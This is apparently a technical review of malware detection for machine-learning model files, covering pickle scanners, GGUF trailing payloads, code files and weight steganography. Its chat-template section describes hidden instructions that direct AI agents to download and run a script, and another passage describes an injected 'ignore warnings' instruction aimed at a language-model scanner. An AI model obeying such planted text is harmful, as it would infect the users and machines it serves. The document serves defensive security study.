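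| ClamAV, first collection | 4 | 1,500 | 400 |
| ClamAV, PickleBall collection | 27 | 8,500 | 320 |
| ModelScan, Kellas and colleagues | 89 | 63,500 | 710 |
| picklescan, Ali and Case | 94 | 63,500 | 680 |

Reviewers waste less time per malicious file caught with ClamAV than with Picklescan, but only because ClamAV raises few alarms of any kind. Picklescan catches far more malicious files but also raises 63,500 false alarms, too many for any hub to check by hand. Both comparisons are rough because ClamAV's false-alarm rates are based on one file in one case and two in the other.

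Ali and Case ran ModelScan, picklescan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 actual uploads. They inspected by hand the 565 models flagged by at least one scanner and confirmed eight as malicious. Only one alarm in 71 was correct, even though the sample had about eight times as many malicious files as assumed in the example. The total of 565 is surprisingly low, given that Fickling flagged all 252 harmless files in their other test. Perhaps few of the 10,000 models contained pickles, or Ali and Case counted only Fickling's more serious warnings.

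Even Hugging Face's strongest warning may be mostly wrong on popular models. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 recent pickles that the hub marked unsafe and found them all harmless. Most were versions of Ultralytics' YOLO, an image-recognition model that uses `getattr` when it loads.

In the million-file example, a scanner that caught all 100 malicious files would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct, and one that caught only four would need a rate of 0.0004%. None of the test collections is large enough to measure such rates. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 648 harmless files, its true rate could still be almost 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to scan about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm. Hugging Face has more than enough harmless pickles for this.

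### No test of byte n-grams on model files

There appears to be no published test of a byte n-gram classifier on pickles or other model files. The closest is a test of the classifier by Ohayon and colleagues, but that classifier parses the pickle first and counts only opcodes, leaving out the names of imported functions, which byte n-grams would include. Accuracy figures for byte n-gram classifiers on Windows programs are a poor substitute, because those classifiers relied heavily on program headers and on library names that do not occur in most pickles.

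The main obstacle is a shortage of malicious files. The classifier for Windows programs that Raff and colleagues replaced in 2025 was trained on about 2.5 million files. The four collections described here have 79, 84, 92 and 41 malicious files, and the 92 include nearly all of the 84. Many of the files are also near-copies. Nine of the 41 models that Ali and Case found came from a single Hugging Face user. A classifier trained on some of the nine and tested on the others could score well by recognising that user's habits.

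A classifier can also wrongly flag harmless files from a different collection. The best opcode classifier from Ohayon and colleagues passed 97% of harmless files from its own collection but only 61% of those from the PickleBall collection. Byte n-grams capture more incidental detail than opcode counts, including the names of layers and libraries, so a classifier that used them could easily have the same problem.

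A useful test would therefore put all files from one uploader in either the training set or the test set. It would extract the pickles first, so that the classifier could not learn from the weights or the archive. It would also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, such as 0.01%, and include enough harmless files to measure that rate. The detection rate would still be imprecise if the test had few malicious files. The scores that Ohayon and colleagues report for their own classifier are consistent with a test set of only 16 malicious files, where each additional detection raises the rate by about six percentage points.

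## Payloads in weights, trailing bytes, templates and code files

Some malicious model repositories contain no pickle files, and a few don't include a model at all. The harmful part may be a program attached to the end of a weights file, text in the template that formats conversations, or a Python script next to the model. Researchers have also hidden data in the weights themselves.

### A scan of every public model repository

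On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, and published the results the next day as Malspark. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, which held 2.56 petabytes of weights. Reading all of those weights in one day would require about 30 GB per second, so the scan probably read only the small parts of each file that describe its contents.

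The five malicious repositories found came from two accounts. All five had harmful chat templates, and two also had a Windows program after the last weight.

| Account and model | Program after the weights | What the chat template does | Downloads by 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion weights | Yes, stored plainly | Tells the model to open every reply with a command | 1,488 |
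| Mir2k, Inkling-2-Mini | Yes, compressed | The same | 458 |
| timdedid, three identical copies of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights | No | Orders AI agents to download and run a script | 482 |

The program is a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer. It also steals saved passwords and mines cryptocurrency. It starts only if the user runs the command that the model prints, not when the model loads.

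Nobody knows how many computers were infected, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026). Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the total of 2,428 downloads is not a count of victims, although the headline of Düzgün's post treats it as one. People who downloaded the Mir2k models before 26 November got the trojan without the template that leads users to start it.

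Faisal reports that Hugging Face disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, and that they had been downloaded 2,807 times by 28 November. Disabling a repository does not remove copies people already have.

Five malicious repositories among 226,310 is about 22 per million, close to the 19 per million that Ali and Case found when they left out test uploads. However, Düzgün's scan could find only the kinds of attack it looked for.

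### Bytes after the last weight

A GGUF file starts with a header and a metadata table. Next come a table of tensors, which gives the position and size of each array of weights, and the weights themselves. A program can calculate from the table where the model ends:

`end of model = start of weights + largest (offset + size) of any tensor`

Suppose the weights start at byte 4,096, and the file has one tensor of 8,000,000 bytes at offset 0 and another of 2,000,000 bytes at offset 8,000,000. The model then ends at byte 10,004,096. If the file is 21,474,096 bytes long, it has 11.47 MB of extra data after the model. A few extra bytes may be padding, but 11.47 MB is too much, and it is the size of the trojan in the Mir2k models.

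This check needs only the header, the tensor table and the file's length, so it takes about as long for a 100 GB model as for a small one. It also works equally well on plain and compressed programs because it doesn't examine the extra bytes.

Compression makes a payload much harder to detect by byte patterns. Nearly every Windows program contains the sentence "This program cannot be run in DOS mode", whose 38 characters will not occur in weights by chance. A GGUF file has little reason to contain it, so a signature for that sentence could flag the uncompressed file even if nobody had seen the trojan before. Compression removes the sentence and every other recognisable string. Compressed data also looks nearly random, much as weights do, so a byte n-gram classifier would have little basis for telling them apart.

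ClamAV may have missed even the plain program because the file may have been too large to scan. At four bits per weight, a common choice for GGUF files, 9 billion weights take up 4.5 GB, more than twice ClamAV's maximum. Cornelißen reports that Hugging Face's documentation limits virus scanning to files under 2 GB. This limit does not appear in the July 2026 version of Hugging Face's page on malware scanning, so the company may have added it later. If the limit applies, most large weights files on the hub are not scanned for viruses.

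Antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files, according to ThreatRoundup. The files' size may explain this, or the trojan may have been too new for any engine to have a signature.

A check of the file's length would also have flagged both models at upload, when a template scan would have found nothing. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates and replaced the templates only on 26 November. Hugging Face scans at every commit, so it could have run both checks at the right time.

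The safetensors loader itself checks for trailing bytes. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of the header, and the header lists the range of bytes that each tensor occupies. The ranges must follow each other without gaps and end exactly where the file ends. With a 1,000-byte header and 10,000,000 bytes of weights, the file must be 10,001,008 bytes long, and the loader rejects it if it is one byte longer. This rule is meant to prevent polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once, such as a model that is also an archive.

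A GGUF user gets no such protection by default. Loaders such as llama.cpp and LM Studio ignore the extra bytes, and Düzgün found no runtime that warns about them. He published a free tool, gguf-radar, that finds trailing bytes and suspicious templates without running anything. It can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. It also covers two other hiding places, which he reproduced in the lab but did not find in real attacks. Cornelißen had not tested the tool, which was then two days old, and advised users to read its code and run it in isolation.

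### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program in Jinja2, a language for filling in text. Before each reply, it turns the conversation into the exact text that the model reads. GGUF files store the template in their metadata. Repositories with safetensors or PyTorch weights usually keep it in a separate text file, so the safetensors length check does not detect a harmful template. Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that people who scan only a model's weights before loading it have not checked the template, although it runs on every prompt.

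Loaders written in C++ run templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. The malicious templates used ordinary template features to add text to the conversation without it appearing in the chat window, so they did not need to escape the engine. In the Mir2k models, the added text was an instruction to begin each answer with a command that the attacker hoped the user would copy.

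The timdedid templates targeted AI agents that can run commands. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Researchers had described this kind of attack before Düzgün found it in real uploads. In July 2025, the company Pillar Security showed that instructions could be hidden in GGUF templates. In 2026, Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines (the programs that run models). Their tests included instructions that stay inactive until a certain phrase appears.

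A template is readable text near the start of a GGUF file, so a scanner can extract it from a model of any size without reading the weights. Known templates are then easy to match. The three timdedid files were identical, so one hash identifies all of them. According to ThreatRoundup, Düzgün also reported a copy on Ollama, another site that distributes models. On 29 November, Cornelißen compared the hash in Ollama's listing with the one from Düzgün's analysis, without downloading the model. The hashes matched, and the copy was still available, with 173 downloads listed.

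New malicious templates are harder to detect because an attacker can phrase an instruction in many ways and in any language. The one in the Mir2k models was in French. Single words are weak evidence, since the template of a model built for agents may legitimately mention tools and commands. The four YARA rules that Malspark published with its report should find copies and close variants of these attacks, but probably not a differently worded one.

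Comparing a template with the original developer's may work better. Many community models are altered copies of a well-known model, so a hub could show users any text added to the template. This would also flag harmless improvements, but a person can read a few changed lines quickly. Users of llama.cpp can already avoid the problem by supplying a template they have reviewed, which replaces the one in the file.

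### Code files next to the model

Some models have an architecture that the usual loading library does not support, so their uploaders include Python files that build it. Hugging Face's transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` option. Doing so lets the uploader run arbitrary code on the user's machine, as a malicious pickle would.

JFrog, which supplies one of Hugging Face's scanners, reported such an attack on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a supposed Llama model whose settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python files. If anyone loaded the model with the option on, a program that collected passwords and access keys would have run before the software read any weights.

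The uploader had put the same program in two pickle files and written a chat template that tried to break out of the template engine. PyTorch has refused such pickles by default since version 2.6, and transformers runs templates in a sandbox, so these common defaults would have stopped both the pickles and the template. However, some servers run templates without a sandbox.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys and database password on Hugging Face. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent.

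Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights and no pickle. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

An import scanner has nothing to read in a repository without a pickle, but a byte scanner can still check a Python script because it is plain text and a signature can match any line of it. JFrog published two YARA rules for this campaign. As with web scripts, malicious code is hard to distinguish by signature because legitimate programs also read settings and send data over the network. This program had no suspicious server address to match either, because it sent the stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face.

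Flagging repositories that are presented as models but contain code and no weights could help where patterns fail. This check needs only the list of files. It would also flag some legitimate repositories, such as those that publish only a model's code, so it suits a review queue better than automatic blocking.

Fakes of this kind have had many more downloads than the GGUF models, at least by the hub's counter. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a script, `loader.py`, that downloaded a program for stealing passwords and other data from Windows computers. The repository had over 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reported about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, but also a suspicion that someone had inflated the count to make the repository look trustworthy.

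Further analysis turned up six more repositories with a similar loader. Byte signatures work well against this kind of reuse, since a signature for the shared parts of the script could have found all seven. In October, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) reported a large group of fake models on Hugging Face that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. One of the most popular contained no neural network.

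### Data hidden in the weights

The lowest-order bits of a 32-bit weight have almost no effect on its value, so a model can work normally after someone has replaced them with other data. Düzgün traces this idea to EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the weights of models in the lab. No antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged those models. This is expected, because scattering the malware among the weights breaks up the run of bytes that a signature looks for.

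Data hidden in weights cannot run by itself. Another program has to extract and start it, and that program must reach the victim's computer through a pickle, a script or some other route. A scanner therefore has a better chance of finding the program than the hidden data.

One defence tests for altered low-order bits. In a model trained with 32-bit numbers, these bits are close to random, with about as many ones as zeros. Among a million random bits, the number of ones falls between 498,500 and 501,500 about 99.7% of the time. Bits from an ordinary program might be only 45% ones, or about 450,000 in a million, which the test would clearly flag. Detection is even easier in a model converted from 16 to 32 bits, because the conversion leaves the lowest bits at zero.

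Compressed or encrypted data is itself nearly random, so simple counts miss it in models trained with 32-bit numbers. Researchers have also trained classifiers to tell normal weights from altered ones, but the altered examples were made in the lab, and a classifier may not recognise data hidden in a different way.

The other approach is to destroy any hidden data without first detecting it. Rounding the weights does this as a side effect. A 32-bit number has 23 bits for its fraction and a half-precision 16-bit number has 10, so conversion discards the lowest 13. Many models already come in 16 bits or fewer, which leaves less room for hidden data but also less precision to spare.

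NeuPerm, which Gilkarov and Dubin, two of the three authors of *SafePickle*, published in 2025, reorders the weights instead. The method relies on the fact that the units within a layer of a neural network have no natural order. Take a small network with two inputs and two hidden units, and ignore everything except the weights:

| | Original | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first hidden unit | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
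| Weights into the second hidden unit | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Weights from the hidden units to the output | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Hidden values for the inputs 1 and 1 | 3, 7 | 7, 3 |
| Output | 5 × 3 + 6 × 7 = 57 | 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 = 57 |

Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the model's output, because each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. The file then stores the weights in a different order, so a program that expects the hidden data in its original order will read nonsense. A layer with 4,096 units has about 10^13,000 possible orders, so a hub can pick one at random. Gilkarov and Dubin report that this has little or no effect on the model's performance and that it also works on large language models.

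Reordering a file changes its hash, so it no longer matches the developer's original. Users who check downloads by hash would have to trust whoever reordered the file, or check the original and reorder it themselves.

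## What changes when attackers can read the patterns

The tests described so far used fixed collections of files, but attackers on a hub can respond to the scanner. If they can read its patterns, they can check a file before uploading it and change it if the scanner would flag it. A detection rate measured on old files is then a poor guide to how well the scanner will detect a careful attacker's next uploads.

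### Which patterns are public

Anyone can download ClamAV's signature database, and its manual explains the format well enough to read the entries. Malware researchers often publish YARA rules with their findings, as Düzgün did for the GGUF trojans. Developers of the main import scanners also publish their source code, including the lists of dangerous imports. Picklescan's download page on PyPI, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, offers the complete source. Protect AI publishes the source of ModelScan, and Trail of Bits' *Fickling* links to Fickling's code on GitHub.

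Other checks run only on their owners' servers. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* outlines how its verification system evaluates the code a model runs when it loads, but does not give the rules. Cisco has said equally little about how Cerberus produces its verdicts, and Protect AI sells Guardian as a commercial product.

Makers of commercial antivirus products do not publish their signatures, but they install them on customers' computers, where a determined person can study them. Raff and colleagues cite reverse-engineering work that found these products still depend heavily on signatures, although their makers advertise machine learning.

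A scanner on a private server still reveals some of what it detects if the hub displays its verdicts. An attacker can upload a file to Hugging Face and see which scanners flag it, but the hub then has a copy of the file and a record of the account that uploaded it.

### Why private testing favours the attacker

A private test leaves no such record. The argument against public patterns runs as follows:

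1. An attacker runs the public scanner on a file at home. If the scanner flags the file, the attacker has lost a little time, and nobody else knows.
2. The attacker changes the file and uploads it only once the scanner passes it. The hub therefore never receives the versions that its public patterns would have caught.
3. When someone eventually recognises the uploaded file as malicious, a defender writes a new pattern and publishes it.
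4. The attacker can read the new pattern as soon as the defender's users can, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose each new variant of an attack has an independent 1% chance of passing a scanner, so an attacker needs 100 attempts on average. If the attacker has to test by uploading, the hub flags about 99 files before one gets through, which is ample warning. But an attacker who can test privately uploads only the file that passes. An attacker who can read the pattern does not have to guess and needs far fewer attempts.

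Some people test publicly, as the owners of the "bypass" models that Ali and Case found seem to have done, but nobody can count how many test privately.

### What theory rules out

Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no program can always tell correctly whether another program is a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that spreads by altering other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. If a procedure D gave the right answer for every program, a programmer could write a program P that runs D on P and does the opposite of what D predicts, so D would be wrong about P.

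| D's verdict on P | What P does next | Whether P is a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Infects nothing | No |
| Not a virus | Infects other programs | Yes |

Both verdicts are wrong, so no such procedure can exist. The argument also works for harmful acts other than infection, such as stealing passwords. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other problems in malware analysis, including whether a sample matches a given template and whether a program unpacks hidden code and runs it.

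The proof rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. A scanner can avoid either error alone by flagging every file or none. Cohen suggested that people might accept some errors of both kinds in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends aiming for methods that work well in practice.

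Cohen also wrote that someone can build a scheme to detect any particular virus, but that someone can also write a virus that gets past any particular scheme. He warned that an attacker who knows an alarm threshold can stay below it, so he proposed thresholds that change. The byte n-gram classifier that Raff and colleagues built for the US government has a little of this protection, because they advise each user to set a threshold to suit their own needs. An attacker who obtained the classifier would still not know what score triggers an alarm at a given site.

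Cohen's theorem relies on a program P that calls D and then chooses between two actions, but the pickle machine has no conditional instructions. A pickle can do this only by importing functions that run ordinary Python code. Without imports, a pickle can build only basic values, and a program can work out exactly which ones by reading the pickle once from start to finish.

Cohen listed three kinds of system that might resist viruses: those that share nothing, those that limit how far shared information can travel, and those that cannot treat arbitrary data as a program. In 1987 he considered only the second practical. For model files, the third is more practical than the second. Hubs exist to share files widely, but weights are only numbers and do not need to run, so formats such as safetensors can give up the ability to carry a program and lose little.

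### How varied attack code can be

Cohen's program P is contrived, and attackers don't need it to get past a real scanner. A more practical problem is whether the variants of an attack share any bytes. *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2007) studied this for decoders, short pieces of machine code that decode a disguised payload just before it runs. An attacker can disguise the payload differently in each copy, so a signature writer would hope to find constant bytes in the decoder.

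The researchers found that working decoders vary too much for either signatures or byte statistics to describe them as a class. They estimated that covering every 30-byte decoder could take on the order of 2^240 signatures, or about 10^72. This is an upper limit because it counts every possible 30-byte string, most of which are not working decoders, and because one signature with wildcards can cover many strings. But even if only one string in 10^50 worked, there would be about 10^22 working decoders, far more than any database could hold.

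Song and colleagues accept that signatures work in the short term, because defenders have become quick at isolating new samples and writing patterns for them, but they expect signatures to lose value over time. They recommend describing normal content instead and treating everything else as suspect, which is the idea behind allowlists. They also advise defenders to keep this description secret, so that attackers have to guess what to imitate.

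The result applies only partly to pickles. A script or machine code inside a pickle can vary just as much, and the same text can be encoded in many ways. But a pickle that runs code normally has to import something first, and there are far fewer Python functions than 30-byte strings, so import patterns have less variety to cover than payload patterns. The main problem with import patterns is false alarms, since harmless models import some of the same functions.

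### Why public patterns still catch attackers

Many attackers do not test their files carefully or write their own code. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, note that malware authors have a long history of copying code from one another. Attackers on model hubs do the same. HiddenLayer's three pickles carried stagers from well-known tools, seven repositories shared the loader from the fake OpenAI model, and the three timdedid models were identical. One pattern for the shared part catches every copy. But because defenders found all of these cases, careless reuse is probably less common than the cases suggest.

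A new pattern can also expose every copy of the malicious file already in circulation. The attacker then has to edit the file and also build up downloads and a reputation again under a new account.

Defenders often need much less time to write a pattern than to find out that a file is malicious. AutoYara needed at most eight minutes per malware family. Raff and Nicholas cite an estimate of about 10 hours for an expert to characterise one malicious Windows program, and a survey in which analysts' answers ranged from hours to weeks. For this reason, they doubt that signatures can keep up with the growth of malware. Pickles should take less time to analyse, because the program is short and the script inside is often readable.

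A hub can also require each file to pass several scanners. If four scanners each missed half of an attacker's variants, and their misses were independent, only one variant in 16 would pass all four. Real scanners are less independent. Raff and Nicholas report that many antivirus engines give correlated verdicts, and that some seem to change their verdicts to follow other engines.

The argument is weaker still because the attacker can run all the public scanners at home. Adding a fifth public scanner to the hub gives the attacker more work but no new uncertainty. If a private scanner detects 30% of the files that pass every public scanner, however, the attacker faces a 30% risk of detection that testing at home can't reveal. JFrog says its scanner flags some models that Hugging Face does not mark as dangerous, and vice versa, so the two seem to complement each other.

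An attacker can test a file only against the patterns that exist that day, but the file may stay on the hub for years. If the hub rescans old files, newer patterns may catch it. JFrog says it scans public models every few hours. Hugging Face's documentation describes a scan at each commit, which on its own would not check an unchanged repository against newer patterns. Later patterns can make a big difference, as they did for the Windows malware initially missed in Raff and colleagues' test.

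Rescanning comes too late for people who have already downloaded the file. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reportedly received its downloads within 18 hours, so a defender would have had to find the file, write a pattern and rescan the hub in that time to protect those users.

### The flaws found in picklescan

People who can read a scanner's rules can also report mistakes in them. Picklescan has the longest public record of this among the scanners discussed here. *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities*, a page that collects data from the CVE Program's public catalogue of security flaws, gives these figures:

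| Measure | picklescan |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the catalogue since 2025 | 58 |
| Average severity, on a scale up to 10 | 7.8 |
| Flaws with a public demonstration of how to exploit them | 54 |
| Flaws on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited | 0 |

A score of 7.8 counts as high severity. People have reported more than two flaws a month on average since the records began in 2025.

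The number of separate flaws may be somewhat lower. GitLab has since marked one picklescan advisory, *GHSA-93mv-x874-956g* (2025), as a duplicate of another. Ecosyste.ms, which counts security advisories for software packages, lists 39 for picklescan, probably from an earlier date. Even 39 is a lot for such a small program, given that Ecosyste.ms lists 89 for Django, a much larger and older web framework.

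Picklescan's maintainer seems to have kept up with the reports. Snyk's page on the project lists no known security issues and rates its maintenance as healthy. The reports help people who run the current version but leave those on old versions worse off, because 93% of the flaws have a public demonstration.

The count of flaws depends on how many people looked as well as how many mistakes there were. Outsiders cannot search a private scanner's rules in the same way, so the count does not show that private scanners have fewer flaws. The zero in the last row is also weak evidence that attackers leave picklescan's flaws alone, because the two models that ReversingLabs found were real uploads that got past picklescan, even if their owner was only testing.

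### Classifiers that added bytes cannot fool

An attacker who can read a byte n-gram classifier's weights can lower a malicious file's score by adding n-grams with negative weights, without changing what the file does. Adding bytes cannot stop a signature from matching if the signature only requires certain strings to be present.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, removed this weakness by not allowing any negative weights. Their classifier flags a file if

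`w_1·x_1 + w_2·x_2 + … + w_n·x_n ≥ |b|`, with every `w_j ≥ 0`

Here `x_j` is 1 if the file contains n-gram j and 0 if it does not, and b is a negative constant that training also sets. After each training step, the program resets any negative weight to zero. Adding bytes to the end of a file can only change some `x_j` from 0 to 1, and each change adds `w_j` to the sum, so the sum cannot fall. Removing an n-gram with a positive weight does lower the sum.

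The four-file example with the 2-grams DEAD, BEEF and 0000 shows the effect of ruling out negative weights. The ordinary classifier gave BEEF a negative weight. A classifier trained on the same files, again with C = 10 but with a constant b and no negative weights, gives DEAD a weight of 3.93 and both BEEF and 0000 a weight of zero, with b = −1.96.

| File contains | Ordinary classifier | Non-negative classifier |
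|---|---|---|
| DEAD | 92% | 88% |
| DEAD and BEEF | 50% | 88% |
| none of the three | 50% | 12% |
| BEEF | 8% | 12% |

Adding BEEF to a malicious file no longer helps the attacker. However, in the third row, a file with no evidence either way now counts as probably harmless, so a new kind of malware that shares no n-grams with the training files will pass.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on Windows programs, with 2 million files for training and 80,000 for testing. Both classifiers started from the million most common 6-grams. The simulated attacker knew everything about the classifier but could only add to a file.

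| | Ordinary | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Malicious files detected without an attack | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Alarms that were correct | 92.6% | 91.5% |
| Of the malicious files detected without an attack, share that passed after the attacker added 41 harmless n-grams | 100% | 0% |

Without an attack, the non-negative classifier missed 11.5% of malicious files, about nine times as many as the ordinary one. That is a large drawback if few attackers add harmless bytes. Fleshman and colleagues suggest running both classifiers and switching to the non-negative one if there are signs of an attack. Neither would suit a hub at these settings. If about half the test files were malicious, as the accuracy figures suggest, each classifier flagged roughly 8% of harmless files, which is 800 times the 0.01% that a hub might need.

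The guarantee is harder to keep in neural networks. In the same study, 0.6% of malicious files still got past a non-negative version of MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. The network had learned to count the padding after short files as weak evidence of malware, so lengthening a file could lower its score by reducing the padding. Fleshman and colleagues proposed a simple fix, but *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites three later studies that found the non-negative MalConv vulnerable to added bytes. Its own detector, which has two neural components, fully resisted added code only when neither component had negative weights. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, proposed the same rule in the same month as Fleshman and colleagues, then tried looser versions to recover the lost accuracy. Logistic regression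 on the presence of n-grams has only one layer of weights, so the guarantee is exact for that kind of classifier.

This protection covers only additions, however. Fleshman and colleagues point out that an attacker can still rewrite or pack a program, and they rely on this being difficult for Windows programs, where changing a random byte usually breaks something. Rewriting a Python script inside a pickle is much easier, so the non-negative rule would protect a pickle scanner less. It would also not help against a payload like the compressed trojan in the GGUF files, which contains few n-grams that any classifier could recognise and would score as low as a file with no evidence of malware.

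## Checks that read the pickle program or restrict loading

Because a pickle normally has to import something before it can run code, several tools check its imports instead of its bytes. Some read the pickle and report what they find. Others load the file but refuse any import that a model should not need.

### Import scanners with denylists

Picklescan and ModelScan compare the imports in a model file with a list of dangerous functions and report suspicious imports, each with a severity rating.

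McRee (2025), in *ModelScan*, demonstrates the scanner on a PyTorch sentiment classifier. ModelScan found no issues in the original model. McRee then added a command that reads stored Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command and still made the expected prediction, so a user would have noticed nothing. ModelScan reported the command as critical.

These scanners can fail because they cannot find or read the pickle. Qin and colleagues got a result from ModelScan for only 833 of their 1,051 files, and from picklescan for 1,033. Cisco generated random pickles that followed the format's rules, and some made several scanners crash or stop early. The developers fixed this in picklescan 0.0.32 and Fickling 0.1.5.

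A scanner can also miss an attack because its denylist is incomplete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* argues that nobody can compile a complete denylist, because it would have to cover every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. To test this, the company uploaded a malicious pickle with an unlisted import to Hugging Face, and the scanners there did not flag it.

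Denylists also cause many false alarms. Ohayon and colleagues report an estimate that about 98% of the files flagged on Hugging Face are harmless, and each one takes work to clear. Kellas and colleagues describe a model with over a million downloads, used to find names in English text, that triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner. To establish that it was harmless, they had to review its operations and then read the source code of flair, the library that made it.

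### Allowlists

An allowlist scanner flags every import that is not on its list. Picklescan sorts imports into safe, dangerous and unknown, so a user can use it as a denylist by rejecting only the dangerous imports, or as an allowlist by rejecting the unknown ones too.

Default-deny is better than a denylist at catching new attacks. Qin and colleagues built two malicious files around a weakness that earlier work on scanners had not examined. ModelScan, which has only a denylist, read both files but did not flag them. Picklescan flagged both, but only because they contained an unrecognized import.

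Counting unknown imports also produces more false alarms, which apparently explains why picklescan's false alarms on the harmless PickleBall files rose from 16 to about 95. Qin and colleagues got 177 false alarms on 697 other harmless files.

A list made for machine-learning models should do better, and Trail of Bits published one for its tool Fickling in September 2025. The company examined the imports in 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and found that most files used the same few. It then allowed only those that met four conditions. A permitted import cannot:

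- run code or cause code to run, in any form;
- read or change the attributes or items of an object;
- import other objects or get hold of ones already in memory;
- load further serialized data.

The second condition rules out `getattr`, which Ultralytics' YOLO models use when they load, so this list would presumably reject them.

Trail of Bits tested Fickling's allowlist on clean files from Hugging Face and on malicious files made by inserting payloads into the clean ones. Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. Catching the malicious files was nearly automatic, since it required only that the payloads' functions not be on the list. The 99% figure may be optimistic because the clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the list, and Trail of Bits does not say in its post whether the two sets overlapped.

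Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged nearly every harmless file, but they used its default check, which is much stricter than its list of allowed imports for machine learning. A programmer turns on the list separately with one line of code. Fickling then checks each import while Python loads a pickle and stops at the first one that is not allowed. Users can add imports to the list.

### Scanners that look at how a pickle uses its imports

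A list of names cannot settle the case of `getattr`, which appears in both harmless and malicious files. DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, looks at what the pickle does with each import:

1. The user gives it a model file and, if necessary, the function that normally loads such files.
2. DITTO lets that function find and unpack the pickle, then takes over before the pickle runs. It therefore reads the same pickle that the real loader would.
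3. It simulates the pickle machine. Where the pickle would import or call something risky, DITTO records the step and puts a placeholder on the stack.
4. It discards the steps that have no connection with a risky import. This cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
5. A language model reads the remaining steps and decides whether they look like an ordinary model being rebuilt.

In one malicious file, only two of 258 steps remained, one that imported `eval` and one that used it to run text as code. In a harmless YOLO model, the steps included a `getattr` call that fetched a method of the model's own detection layer.

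DITTO read all 1,051 files. It caught all 92 malicious ones and raised an average of seven false alarms on the 959 harmless ones (0.7%). It took 4.2 seconds per file, about 20 times as long as picklescan, and the language model accounted for 96% of that time.

DITTO's results depend on which language model it uses. The default is DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that only print a message. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. Qin and colleagues examined the 20 false alarms from three runs of the default version. In seven, the language model described the file as harmless but then labeled it malicious. The records of the other 13 did not contain enough information to determine the cause.

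An attacker can also write text in the pickle that is addressed to the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once, with an instruction to ignore warnings, and DITTO still caught the attack. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

### Counting opcodes

SafePickle, the classifier that Ohayon and colleagues built, ignores the names of imports altogether. It reads a pickle's opcodes with Python's pickletools module and calculates how large a share of the program each opcode makes up:

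`f_i = count(opcode_i) / Σ_j count(opcode_j)`

The pickle of `[1, '2', {3: 4}]` has 15 instructions. MEMOIZE and BININT1 each occur three times, so each has a frequency of 3/15, or 20%. The other nine opcodes each occur once and have a frequency of 6.7%. Opcodes that do not occur have a frequency of zero. The frequencies add up to one whatever the size of the file. A classifier trained on labelled files uses them to predict whether a file is malicious.

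This method does not need a list of functions, and the text of a payload does not affect its results. However, it cannot distinguish two pickles that call different functions in the same way.

The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. On the researchers' own collection it detected 87.5% of malicious files and passed 96.9% of harmless ones, with a published F1 of 90.0%. They compare this with 62.8% for Fickling, the best of the existing scanners, but the two figures seem to be calculated differently. The rates fit a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with 14 detections and four false alarms:

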